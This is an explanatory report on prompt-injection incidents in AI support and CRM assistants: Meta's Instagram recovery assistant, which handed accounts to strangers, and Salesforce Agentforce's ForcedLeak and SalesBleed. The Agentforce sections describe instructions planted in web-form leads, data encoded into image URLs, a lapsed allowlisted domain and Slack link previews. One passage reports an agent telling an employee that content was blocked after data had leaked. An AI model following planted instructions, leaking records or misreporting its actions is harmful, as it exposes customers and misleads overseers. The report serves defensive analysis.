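# Prompt-injection incidents in customer-support, chat and email assistants, 2025–2026

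## How text from outside can steer an assistant

In a prompt injection attack, an outsider places instructions in text that software built on an AI language model reads, and the software follows them. The programmer Simon Willison coined the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), a day after Riley Goodside showed that a translation program would abandon its task if the text to be translated contained an instruction to do something else. Within the week, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that answered posts about remote work, and strangers soon got it to post nonsense and threats.

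That bot could do little more than embarrass its owner, but by 2025 companies had connected language models to customer records, mailboxes and user accounts. The resulting products, called assistants, answer people and may also look up data or take actions. Examples include the chat window on a shop's website, a helper that summarises a mailbox and a bot that joins a workplace chat.

### What the model receives

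A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It keeps no memory between calls, so the program around it has to send all the relevant text each time. This text is called the context. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025), a study of chatbot plugins on public websites, lists what goes into it: the system prompt, in which the developer sets out the assistant's job, then the earlier messages, then any text from external sources. Many assistants can also call functions, known as tools, to do things like search customer records, and the results go into the context as well.

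OpenAI (2025) published the exact text layout that its gpt-oss models use. In one worked example, the developer's message specifies a friendly tone and lists weather functions, and a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model writes a request for the weather function and stops, because it cannot run anything itself. The surrounding program runs the function, gets back "sunny" and a temperature of 20, and adds this to the end of the text. It then sends the developer's message, the question, the model's own working, the request and the result through the model again so that the model can write an answer.

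Special markers divide the sequence into messages and give each one a role (system, developer, user, assistant or tool). When messages conflict, their roles determine which takes priority, with system messages ranked highest and tool results lowest. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls this ranking the "Chain of Command". Other companies have their own versions. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), OpenAI's rules give tool outputs no authority to instruct by default, while the hierarchy for Anthropic's Claude is explicitly not strict. Tool outputs range from temperature readings, which can do little harm, to emails from strangers. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should treat any order in such an email only as information about what the email contains.

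Models often follow the ranking of instructions they learned in training, but not reliably, and nothing in the software enforces it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C explains that a model has no separate categories for data and instructions: "there is only ever 'next token'". The role markers are also text, and they go into the same calculation as everything else. Developers can add further labels or warnings around untrusted passages, but according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), these help without creating a hard security boundary.

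*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides some direct evidence of what goes wrong inside a model. The researchers trained small classifiers on models' internal activity, using identical passages under different role labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label itself. They then removed the labels from an ordinary conversation about gardening, or put a wrong label on all of it, and the classifiers' readings hardly changed. How a passage sounded determined the role the classifiers detected. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the classifiers registered the least confusion to 70 percent where they registered the most. Measuring this requires access to a model's internals, so applying the finding to closed commercial models is an inference, though a reasonable one.

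Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, go further and argue that no amount of training can close the gap completely. They start from the fact that a word gets the same numerical representation whether it comes from the developer or from a stranger. The total variation distance (TV) between the representations of trusted and untrusted text is 0 if the two sets look identical and 1 if they never overlap. If both sources are equally likely, even the best possible guess about where a piece of text came from has an error rate of ½(1 − TV), so any overlap leaves some error. The overlap is obvious for single words, but Pant and colleagues assume it for the later, context-dependent stages of the calculation, and their argument depends heavily on that assumption. The theorem also rules out only a perfect guarantee, so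 failures could still be rare. It does not apply to designs in which a separate program outside the model decides which actions to allow.

In practice, determined attackers have often got past defences. In October 2025, fourteen researchers, some of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against attacks that could adapt to each one. Willison (2025) reports in *New prompt injection papers* that the attacks got past most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero. Human testers in a prize competition beat all 12. Ten months later, OpenAI still warned in *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) that retrieved documents and tool responses "may shape behavior as directly as user instructions".

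### Direct injection, indirect injection and two neighbours

In direct injection, the attacker types instructions into the chat with the assistant, as people did with the Twitter bot. In indirect injection, the instructions are in an email, form, web page or record that the assistant reads later, usually while serving someone else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses software to score job applications. A candidate who has no direct contact with that software hides a line in a CV telling it to approve the application.

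*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) points out that when malicious instructions come from outside text, the user is the victim rather than the attacker. A single planted page can reach everyone whose assistant retrieves it.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce something its maker trained it to refuse, such as a recipe for napalm. Kaya and colleagues distinguish the two by who is involved. In jailbreaking, a user works against the model's maker, while injection involves the maker, the application's developer, and an outsider who is either the person chatting or the source of some external text. An injected instruction therefore need not ask for anything forbidden. Forwarding a message or looking up an order is an ordinary task that becomes wrong only because the wrong person requested it, so training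 a model to refuse dangerous requests does little to prevent it. The two can occur together, and Brodt and colleagues treat jailbreaking as a possible second step once the injected text is in the model's context. Willison defines injection more narrowly and would classify many tricks that people type into a chatbot as jailbreaking, but the broader usage, which includes both direct and indirect injection, is now the common one.

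Programmers can usually remove an ordinary software flaw, unlike prompt injection. The standard comparison is SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. If a program pastes a visitor's input straight into a query, the visitor can type commands and the database will run them. Programmers fix this by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database never runs the input. Willison hoped in 2022 that language models might get a similar separation, but in April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current architectures. David C reached much the same view in 2025.

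Real incidents tend to combine a planted instruction that the model follows with an ordinary weakness that lets the damage through, such as a missing check on where data may go. The vendor can repair the ordinary weakness. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison listed more than a dozen products in which people had found this kind of hole since 2023. He noted that the vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route by which data could get out. After a vendor announces a fix, the model may therefore well still follow planted instructions, but following them no longer causes the damage.

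David C suggests dropping the comparison with SQL injection and thinking of the model as a confused deputy, a computer security term for a program that uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix a classical confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable" and so recommends limiting what it can do while confused. An exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X produced a simple rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no access to the mailbox, because the stranger has none.

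### What an attacker needs

Willison describes three conditions for data theft, which he calls the lethal trifecta: the assistant can access private data, it takes in text that an attacker can influence, and it can send data out. If all three hold, an attacker can plant an instruction that makes the assistant collect private data and send it out, which is called exfiltration. An email assistant meets the first two conditions because it reads the user's mail and anyone can write to that address.

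Companies often overlook the ways data can leave an assistant, because some don't look like sending data. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, even just to load an image, and any link the assistant shows its user. How much the victim has to do depends on the route the data takes. A zero-click attack requires only that the victim use the product normally, while a one-click attack also requires the victim to open a link.

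The three conditions cover only data theft. An assistant that can issue refunds, edit records or change account settings can do damage without sending any data out. Willison conceded this gap in November 2025, after Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) had widened the third condition from "can communicate externally" to "can change state or communicate externally". *Agents Rule of Two* also set a rule that an assistant should have at most two of three properties within one session: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the power to change things or communicate externally. If it needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise it.

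Meta illustrates the rule with an imaginary Email-Bot. An attacker sends a spam message instructing the bot to gather the contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The owner can prevent this by letting the bot process mail only from trusted senders, by denying it access to private data, or by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a human has checked the draft. Each option limits what the bot can do, and without access to private data it can do little of an email assistant's work.

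Willison liked the rule but objected to part of the accompanying diagram, which marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as safe. That combination can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" was meant to include any system that matters, and Meta changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk". The rule works under that definition, but only if a company recognises which of its systems matter.

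### One support ticket from form to reply

Suppose a customer fills in a shop's web form to ask why a parcel is late. The form has boxes for a name, an email address, an order number and a message. Outside text enters through every box that accepts free text, including the name box, because the shop doesn't control what a stranger types there.

The shop's system saves the form as a ticket, which may wait an hour or a week before anything else happens. Once saved, the ticket looks like any other record in the company's database, which makes it easy to forget who wrote it.

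An employee opens the ticket and asks the assistant to draft an answer, though some companies start the assistant automatically. The program puts the system prompt, the employee's request and the ticket into one context, which is when the stranger's words reach the model in someone else's session.

The model writes a request to look up the order, and the program runs it with the shop's permissions. If those permissions cover every order in the database and not only this customer's, the assistant could be tricked into misusing them, which is known as the confused deputy problem. The lookup returns a home address, the delivery history and a note to the courier. The context now contains private data, and also more outside text, because the customer wrote the note. A search through old emails or product reviews would add text from other strangers.

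The model drafts a reply to tell the customer that the parcel left the depot on Tuesday and should arrive on Thursday. Data leave the company when the reply is sent to the address on the form, which the customer also supplied. They could leave before then if the employee's screen loads an image from a web address in the draft, or if the assistant has a tool that fetches web pages. The assistant might also request that the ticket be closed, a voucher issued or the delivery address corrected, and the program will carry out each request if nothing checks it first.

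The assistant handles this ticket correctly, but a hostile one would take exactly the same path. OpenAI discusses a very similar set-up, in which an agent summarises customer cases and drafts responses. It warns that when a human checks a draft before it is sent, the agent may already have read sensitive records, and data could still leave by another permitted route. It advises companies to limit both what the agent can read and what it can send, and to require an independent check before it changes records or contacts customers.

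### Grades of evidence, and how flaws become public

Public reports of these attacks describe three kinds of case, which differ in what they prove. In an exploited case, there is evidence that attackers harmed real users. In a live demonstration, researchers made the attack work on the real product, usually against their own accounts. This shows that the product was vulnerable at the time, but not whether any criminal knew that. In a replica demonstration, researchers made the attack work on a copy they built. This can show that a design is dangerous, but the vendor's product may have filters or approval steps that the copy lacks.

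Most reports include two labels, a CVE and a CVSS score. A CVE is a public identifier for a software flaw, consisting of a year and a serial number, and is assigned whether or not anyone has exploited the flaw. A missing CVE means little, since a vendor that repairs a flaw on its own servers may never request one. CVSS is a severity score from 0 to 10, based on factors such as how easily an attacker can reach the flaw, whether a victim has to do something, and how bad the result could be. A flaw can therefore score above 9 without having hurt anyone.

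Most of the known flaws became public through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately, gives the vendor time to fix it, and then publishes. For instance, Aim Labs reported EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, in January 2025, and the fix was out by 11 June, when Willison (2025) commented on it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. Coordinated disclosure protects users until the flaw is fixed, but it also means that the public account usually comes from two interested parties, a finder who may sell security products and a vendor who wants the flaw to seem minor.

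## Meta's support assistant and the Instagram account takeovers

In April and May 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts through the support assistant Meta had built for people who were locked out. They asked the assistant to use a new email address for someone else's account, and the system did not check that the address belonged to the account's owner. The takeovers led to official breach notices, but security specialists disagree about whether they count as prompt injection.

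### An assistant for people who cannot log in

Meta announced the assistant in December 2025. According to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), the company promised it would make account recovery "faster and simpler". In March 2026 Meta said it was extending AI support to all Facebook and Instagram accounts, and that the assistant would be able to reset passwords and do other account maintenance. The product page's slogan, "Solutions, not just suggestions", appears in 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first news report of the takeovers.

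Users who lost an account often couldn't reach a person at Meta who could help. The CyberSec Guru, a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security (2026), wrote that recovering a valuable account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system. Meta credits its automated support agents with a 30 percent rise in 2025 in the number of US and Canadian users who recovered hacked accounts, according to *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, a New York Times report by Isaac and Tan (2026) based partly on internal Meta documents. Most of that gain probably came before this assistant's wide release.

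Account recovery is hard to automate because the person asking has lost the password, and perhaps the phone or mailbox too, so the usual proofs of identity are missing. Someone who can't log in has no rights over the account, and a recovery assistant with only that person's privileges could do nothing. The assistant therefore needs authority that the requester lacks, and its safety depends on how the system verifies that the requester is the owner.

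Meta relied partly on recognising familiar devices and locations, and announced in December that its systems now did this "better than ever". Location is weak evidence, because people can make their connection appear to come from another place. Engadget and Krebs on Security both reported that the attackers did this.

### From talk on Telegram to defaced accounts

People were discussing the weakness on the messaging app Telegram in March 2026, the same month as the wider release. Engadget cites 404 Media for the date of the discussions. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* dates the first mention to late March, citing The CyberSec Guru.

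Meta gives a later date for the abuse itself. Its *Notice of security incident* (2026), addressed to affected users, covers 17 April to 31 May, and the listing in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) has the same starting date. A Malaysian newspaper's reprint of Isaac and Tan's article dates the hackers' discovery of the bug to May in the text but to March in a photo caption. GigaLaw's summary of the same report, *Hackers Exploit Instagram Bug to Change Passwords for 34,000 Accounts*, gives March.

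May is too late if Meta's date of 17 April is right. March and April are compatible with that date, since people may have discussed the weakness for some weeks before using it much. Meta's investigation may also have missed some early takeovers, so 17 April is best read as the date of the earliest abuse that Meta found. The period from then until 31 May is a little over six weeks.

The public noticed the takeovers only at the end, when intruders posted on the Obama White House account over the last weekend of May. The account had been dormant since 2017. The messages derided President Trump and claimed that the White House was "under Shiite control". The intruders also used the account of John Bentivegna, Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force, to compare the war in Iran to Vietnam. On 31 May instructions for the attack spread through several Telegram channels, along with a video from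 pro-Iranian hackers.

Krebs on Security reported on 1 June that the Telegram account that posted the video also linked to screenshots of the defaced accounts. Isaac and Tan reported that internal Meta documents later confirmed that the accounts of the Space Force official and SimpliSafe, a home security company, were among those affected. 404 Media also listed the cosmetics retailer Sephora's account among those taken over that weekend.

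Other attackers wanted money. Very short Instagram usernames are scarce, and people resell them. Krebs on Security reported that the hackers behind the Telegram video said the names taken this way were worth more than half a million dollars. The Decoder reported a combined value of over $1 million for just two of them. Both figures are estimates, not recorded sales.

Jane Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta, got her account back in five to ten minutes, according to the Reuters report reprinted as Inside Retail's *How the Sephora Instagram hack exposed Meta’s AI weakness*. Other victims told 404 Media that they had no way to take their problem to a human.

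Meta says it discovered the abuse on 31 May and turned the recovery tool off that day. On 1 June its spokesman Andy Stone announced on X that the issue was resolved. The Decoder dates an emergency fix to the evening of 29 May, two days before Meta says it discovered the abuse. The 31 May date is more credible because Meta's legal department gave it to state authorities in a formal notice.

Some users reported losing accounts after Stone's announcement, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. These users may have been slow to notice an earlier takeover, or attackers may have found another way in. The Decoder cites only The CyberSec Guru for the claim that a second weakness, in Facebook's recovery process, was still open.

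### The check that failed

Email recovery normally works because the service already has the owner's address. It sends a code or link there, which only someone who can read the mailbox can use.

Here the requester could supply the email address. In the attackers' videos, the assistant sent a code to the new address, the attacker entered it in the chat, and the assistant then offered a password reset. Entering the code showed that the attacker could read mail at that address, but not that they owned the account.

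Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, explains how the tool failed. The tool, which Meta calls High Touch Support, could send a password reset link on request. It should have rejected any request in which the address supplied did not match the one on the account, but "a bug in a separate code path" caused it to send the link anyway. Meta describes a link, whereas the videos show a code and a reset button, but in both versions the system accepted an address that had no connection with the owner.

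The Decoder also repeats a claim by The CyberSec Guru that some attackers got past an automated identity check with AI-generated video of the account owner. Meta mentions no such check in its letter to Nebraska or its notice to users. If the claim is true, a second safeguard also failed for at least some accounts.

The harm came from the assistant's power to change an account. The attacker logged in as the owner and could read everything in the account, so no private data had to leave through the chat. The recovery assistant had all three properties that together call for a human supervisor or some other reliable check under Meta's own Agents Rule of Two. If Meta's explanation is right, its engineers had intended such a check, but it didn't work.

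### Two-factor authentication

Two-factor authentication (2FA) requires a second proof at log-in besides the password, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Instagram users have to switch it on themselves. According to several early reports, the attack defeated 2FA. The Decoder wrote that it "was bypassed entirely", and Tangermann (2026) wrote in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* that changing the email address allowed the hackers to complete 2FA.

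Better evidence suggests that two-factor authentication (2FA) prevented the takeovers. Krebs on Security reported on 1 June that the hackers themselves said the method failed against any account with 2FA. They were showing off their exploit and had no obvious reason to understate it. Four days later Meta told Nebraska that an attacker who had reset a password could log in only if the owner had not enabled 2FA. On 10 June Engadget corrected its article to say that attackers had triggered password resets on accounts with 2FA but had not taken them over.

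The early mistake is understandable because the one-time code in the chat looks like a second factor, although it went to the attacker's own mailbox. A stranger could also change the password on an account with 2FA, which looks much like a takeover to the locked-out owner.

The case that 2FA stopped the attackers depends on the hackers' admission and Meta's description of the log-in process, which agree. Meta's victim count can't confirm this because it included only accounts without 2FA, so it would have missed any protected account that attackers entered.

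Even a code sent by text message, the weakest second factor that Instagram offers, would probably have been enough to stop a takeover, according to Krebs on Security. A second factor protected accounts because the assistant had no control over it. A stranger could get a new password through the assistant but still could not log in without the second factor.

### How many accounts, and where

The Maine listing gives 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. In its letter to Nebraska, Meta reported 37 people affected there and said it had counted users who had no 2FA, whose passwords someone had reset through the tool, and whose accounts an unauthorised person had probably entered. Meta calls its figure an upper bound because some of those log-ins may have been by the real owners.

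Some news reports omitted the qualification that 20,225 was a maximum. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reported it as a minimum, "at least 20,225" people. *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (Muncaster, 2026) treated it as a firm count of compromised accounts. SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse* correctly notes that the true number may be smaller.

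Isaac and Tan describe internal documents that list a larger number of affected accounts, about 34,000, of which 20,000 were breached. Attackers probably triggered a reset on the other 14,000 or so but could not or did not log in, for instance because 2FA stopped them. That would fit Meta's method of counting, though the newspaper report does not state this explicitly. The attackers also took and changed the usernames of more than 3,500 accounts, which suggests that the trade in short names was a substantial part of the affair.

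It is unclear whether the 20,225 people affected lived all over the world or only in the United States. ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) limits the figure to the United States. The Maine listing has no such limit, and its field is for the total number of people affected, including Maine residents. The internal figure of 20,000 breached accounts has no geographical limit either, and the worldwide and American totals are unlikely to both be about 20,000.

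The total of 20,225 victims is very probably worldwide, and the state figures offer a rough check. Maine and Nebraska together have about 1 percent of the US population, so if all the victims were American and spread evenly, about 200 would live in those two states. Meta reported 67. At that rate the American total would be closer to 7,000, with the remaining victims abroad. Two small states are a weak basis for an estimate, and attackers who wanted famous or valuable accounts may have found fewer of them there than in California. Still, the gap is large and consistent with the documents.

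Meta says the intruders could see email addresses, phone numbers, dates of birth, posts, direct messages, activity history and connected accounts, but it does not know what, if anything, they looked at. The notice to users also says that some intruders may have entered linked Facebook or Threads accounts. Because direct messages contain what other people wrote, the intruders could also see messages from people whose own accounts were not accessed, and Meta's total does not include them.

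### Whether this was prompt injection

The security experts Reuters consulted classed the Instagram case as prompt injection, and so did The Decoder. Willison (2026) thought it "hardly even qualifies" and blamed Meta for connecting a chatbot to a process it could run from beginning to end.

His doubt is reasonable, because the attackers used hardly any deception. The message in the video that 404 Media described was a plain request, with no attempt to override the developer's instructions. An owner who had lost access to an old mailbox might write almost the same thing, and the text did not show who was making the request. A filter for hostile wording would have missed it, and a stricter filter would have turned away the customers Meta built the tool for.

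Meta goes further and denies that the AI was a cause at all. "The tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended", Meta wrote to Nebraska, and Stone told the New York Times that back-end checks had failed and that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself". If so, an ordinary web form connected to the same code would have sent the reset link to the same wrong address. The simplicity of the attack supports Meta's account, since an attacker who has to argue with a model or confuse it leaves a more complicated conversation.

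Meta's explanation also calls for caution, because the company is spending heavily on AI and would rather blame a faulty check than a faulty product. Its letter gives no technical detail that would let an outsider test the explanation. The word "separate" is questionable too. However the code was arranged, strangers reached it through the assistant, and Meta states in the same letter that it removed the vulnerable code path from production by disabling the assistant.

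Others describe the case as persuasion. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that chatbots are as vulnerable to trickery as the human support staff whom criminals have long talked into handing over accounts. Engin Kirda, a professor at Northeastern University, told Reuters that scammers who used to target people now target AI agents. In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote that Meta had probably blocked this tactic, but argued that there are many more and that "they cannot be blocked as a class". He thinks the real problem is that chatbots built on language models are not trustworthy enough for this job.

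The Instagram case is weak evidence for Schneier's claim about chatbots, though he may well be right about them in general. Persuasion would matter if Meta had relied on the model to determine who owned an account, or if the model had first refused and then complied, but none of these reports describes either.

Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift described the problem more accurately when he told Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls". The Decoder reports that The CyberSec Guru called it a textbook confused deputy, meaning that the assistant used its own permissions for someone who had none. This explanation fits both the videos and Meta's letter, and it doesn't require the model to have been fooled by a sophisticated trick. The case is direct injection in the broad sense, but it is of the most elementary kind and therefore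 poor evidence of how well models resist cleverer attacks.

What Meta should fix depends on which description is correct. If the company is right, it only needs ordinary code to check that a reset link is going to an address already on the account. With that check in place, nothing typed into the chat can redirect the link. Any other place where an assistant can start a recovery could have the same fault, so it needs the same check.

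If Schneier is right, the comparison blocks one method of attack and attackers will look for another, perhaps getting the assistant to change a phone number or confirm an identity. The safe course would be to stop using the assistant for this work.

A middle course is to keep the assistant and put a fixed check before every action that is hard to undo. The Decoder suggests sending a confirmation to the original address or to a device the owner has already verified. A commenter on Schneier's post proposed never giving the assistant access to the reset codes, so that it could not pass a working code to anyone even if the first check failed.

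Strict checks can lock out real account owners. Some people ask for help because they have lost access to the email address Instagram has on file, and a rule that sends links only to that address keeps them locked out. They need another way to prove their identity or a person to review their case, and Meta's users had found human help very hard to get.

### The repair and what followed

According to its letter, Meta disabled the tool on 31 May and cancelled the outstanding reset links that the faulty route had produced. It then required a security check on every account that might be affected and told the owners to choose new passwords. It promised to fix the email address comparison before relaunching the tool, and to review similar recovery processes across its platforms. These measures are consistent with Meta's explanation, since they change the code around the model rather than the model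 itself.

Meta had fixed the bug and turned the tool off by 12 June, when it notified users. The notice gives no relaunch date, and it is unclear whether Meta has relaunched the tool since.

According to internal documents quoted by Isaac and Tan, Meta "agreed to leave all products on and to pause one ongoing experiment", a chat for forgotten Instagram passwords. This was presumably the recovery tool or a part of it. Every other way to reach Meta's AI support stayed open, so reports that Meta disabled its "AI chatbot" make the shutdown sound wider than it was. In early June, the company also introduced a "business agent" that lets other firms use a chatbot to take bookings and complete transactions on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

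The Decoder reported that Meta at first resisted calling the incident a data breach, on the ground that nobody had broken into its own systems. Within days, Meta was filing notices with state attorneys general. ClaimDepot lists California and Vermont as well as Maine and Nebraska. Filing such a notice does not mean that a regulator has found the company at fault. In a 9 June advisory, *Instagram Users Urged to Enable 2FA After Vulnerability Found* (2026), ThaiCERT told users in Thailand to protect their accounts.

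It is unclear whether any regulator has acted on these notices or any victim has sued. ClassActionU's *Meta Instagram AI Support Tool Data Breach*, a page aimed at possible claimants, suggests that lawyers are interested but is not evidence of a filed case. A proposed class action, Isgur v. Meta Platforms, makes similar complaints but dates from September 2024, before Meta announced the assistant. It accuses the company of letting hackers take over Facebook accounts and giving the owners no way to get them back, according to *Meta Platforms Sued Over ‘Repeated Failure’ to Protect Facebook Accounts*.

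## Customer records in Salesforce Agentforce

Researchers tested Salesforce's AI agents by submitting instructions through a public web form. The agent followed them later, when an employee asked about the resulting record. The researchers never had to contact the agent, unlike the people who took over Instagram accounts by typing requests to Meta's assistant. Security firms published four such findings between August 2025 and September 2026. In three of them the agent leaked company data, and in the other it overwrote customer records. There is no public evidence that criminals used any of these attacks.

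### From a web form to an AI agent

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to keep records of customers, deals and support requests. A standard feature called Web-to-Lead connects a form on a company's public website to this database. Whatever a visitor types into the form is saved as a new lead (a potential customer). Web-to-Case does the same for support requests, and Email-to-Case turns emails sent to a support address into records.

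Strangers can therefore write to the database without an account. Companies often forget to require a login on their support forms, according to *Prompt Mines*, a report by Zenity Labs, the research team of the AI security firm Zenity. A login could help there because most people asking for support are already customers, but a sales enquiry form has to be open to strangers.

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building AI agents that work with these records. An employee might ask an agent to review the newest lead and suggest an answer. The agent fetches the record with a tool, which it can also use to fetch other records. 三村 (2026) reports in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* that the agent Zenity tested in 2026 could read both the leads and the table of accounts, which holds details of companies and deals. Antipov (2026) writes in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* that the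 agent could reach everything the employee using it had permission to see. A sales manager may have permission to see most of the database, but the stranger who filled in the form has no right to see any of it.

This arrangement meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft, because the agent reads private records, takes in text from strangers and can put images and links in its answers.

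### ForcedLeak and the lapsed domain

The security firm Noma reported a flaw, which it named ForcedLeak, to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. According to The Hacker News (2025), the flaw affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on.

Noma's researchers put their instructions in the form's description box. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) reports that the box accepts up to 42,000 characters, which leaves room for long instructions. The record then sat in the database until an employee asked Agentforce about the lead.

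The agent did what the employee asked but also followed the planted instructions. It collected other leads' email addresses and put them in the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's browser loaded the image, it sent the addresses to the researchers' server without the employee clicking anything (a "zero-click" attack).

Salesforce had already tried to block this route with a content security policy, which lists the addresses a browser may load images from, as Willison notes in *ForcedLeak*. The policy should have stopped a request to an unknown server, but the list still included a Salesforce domain whose registration had lapsed. The Register reported on 26 September 2025 that the researchers bought the domain for about $5. The browser then accepted their server because its domain was on the list.

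The Register traced the flaw to a misconfiguration of DNS, the system that matches internet names to servers. The misconfiguration explains how the data got out, but the agent also had to follow a stranger's instructions and collect the data.

ForcedLeak was a live demonstration. Its CVSS score rose from 9.1 to 9.4, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Salesforce declined to tell The Register whether anyone had abused the flaw.

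An attacker needed to control an address on the list. The lapsed domain was still for sale when Noma looked, so probably nobody was using it to steal data then, but another entry on the list could have had a similar weakness. The lack of known victims is not very reassuring because, as SecurityWeek pointed out, an attack that sent data to a trusted domain had a good chance of going unnoticed.

ForcedLeak relied on older techniques, although Sasi Levi, Noma's research lead, said it represented "an entirely new attack surface". Zenity traced the technique of leaking data through images in an AI's answers to June 2023, when the researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated it on a Bing agent. Vendors had known about this risk for two years. Zenity had also presented its own attack through Salesforce's public forms some weeks before Noma published. Aim Labs compared ForcedLeak with EchoLeak, the Microsoft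 flaw it had found earlier in 2025. Both had their own work to promote, but the dates support their accounts.

### What the first repair left open

Salesforce acknowledged Noma's report on 31 July but gave no date for a fix, according to *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* (Paganini, 2025). Salesforce took back the expired domain, and by 8 September it was enforcing Trusted URLs on Agentforce and on Einstein, its AI assistant for the CRM. This control removes web addresses from an agent's output unless they are on an approved list. Noma published its findings on 25 September.

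Recovering the domain closed the specific hole Noma had used. Trusted URLs added a check on the agent's answer, so the browser's list was no longer the only barrier. Salesforce said the patches "prevent output in Agentforce agents from being sent to untrusted URLs".

Like most fixes of this kind, both measures only limited where data could go. The agent could still read the same records and follow instructions in a lead. Salesforce did not claim to have solved prompt injection, which it called "a complex and evolving area".

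A list of permitted addresses is still one of the better defences against this kind of theft. Ordinary code enforces it, so nobody has to recognise a hostile instruction, and rewording the instruction doesn't help an attacker. But the list protects a company only while trusted parties control every domain on it, the checking program interprets each address the same way as the browser that will load it, and the data has no other way out. Salesforce had lost control of a listed domain before ForcedLeak. In 2026, Zenity found errors in the checking program and a second way out through the chat service Slack.

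### SalesBleed

Zenity reported this set of flaws, which it called SalesBleed, on 1 June 2026, almost nine months after Salesforce began enforcing Trusted URLs. The attack started from the same Web-to-Lead form and again took effect when an employee asked the agent to process the new lead. The planted text made the agent look up leads and accounts and put company names, deal sizes and email addresses into an image's URL.

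Trusted URLs should have removed that address, but according to Antipov, the check mishandled some domain endings and special character sequences, so certain unapproved addresses got through. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, says the data left through DNS, while Antipov says it left through a browser's request for an image. In both accounts, the employee did not have to click anything.

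Antipov also reports that the agent could tell the employee that security policies had blocked the content even though the data had already leaked. An employee who saw this notice would reasonably conclude that the defence had worked and would have no reason to alert anyone. The notice suggests that at least one safeguard acted only after the browser had begun to load the answer.

The planted lead stayed in the database, so each new question about it gave the instructions another chance to work. This helps an attacker because models do not always follow planted text.

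The route through Slack depended on link previews. Companies can connect Agentforce to Slack, which automatically fetches information from posted links to show previews. If the agent posted a link with customer data in its address, Slack would contact the attacker's server, again without anyone having to click.

Zenity found a further weakness in the Slack connection. The agent could reply in a discussion without asking the employee to confirm, and the message did not clearly show who had caused it. An outsider could therefore get the company's own agent to post a phishing message, designed to trick people into revealing passwords or other secrets, just by filling in a sales form. Employees who distrust links in a stranger's email may well trust one from the company's own software in an internal channel.

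Poireault writes that Salesforce fully fixed the Trusted URLs bypass on 18 August and that this resolved the issues. 三村 gives a longer timeline, in which Zenity confirmed that fix on 19 August, clearer labelling of Slack posts on 20 August, and the last change, which makes the agent ask the user before it posts, on 21 September. The 18 and 19 August dates are consistent if Salesforce released the fix one day and Zenity tested it the next. But the phishing weakness stayed at least partly open for another month, until shortly before Zenity published on 24 September.

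SalesBleed was also a live demonstration, which Zenity ran in its own research environment. 三村 found no CVE for it and no public evidence of real exploitation. It is unclear how long the address check had been faulty. If it was faulty from the start, customers relied on it for about eleven months.

Apart from the new confirmation step in Slack, the second repair again addressed only how data could get out. Zenity's researchers noted that their planted text could have asked for "anything the subagent's Query Records tool can reach", and fixing the address check does not reduce what the tool can reach. A year earlier, in its comments on ForcedLeak, Zenity had argued that vendors could not completely patch such risks and that companies needed a separate security layer around their agents, which is the kind of product Zenity sells. SalesBleed supports its warning about patches but gives no evidence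 that an added security product would have stopped the attack.

### Capsule Security's disclosure of April 2026

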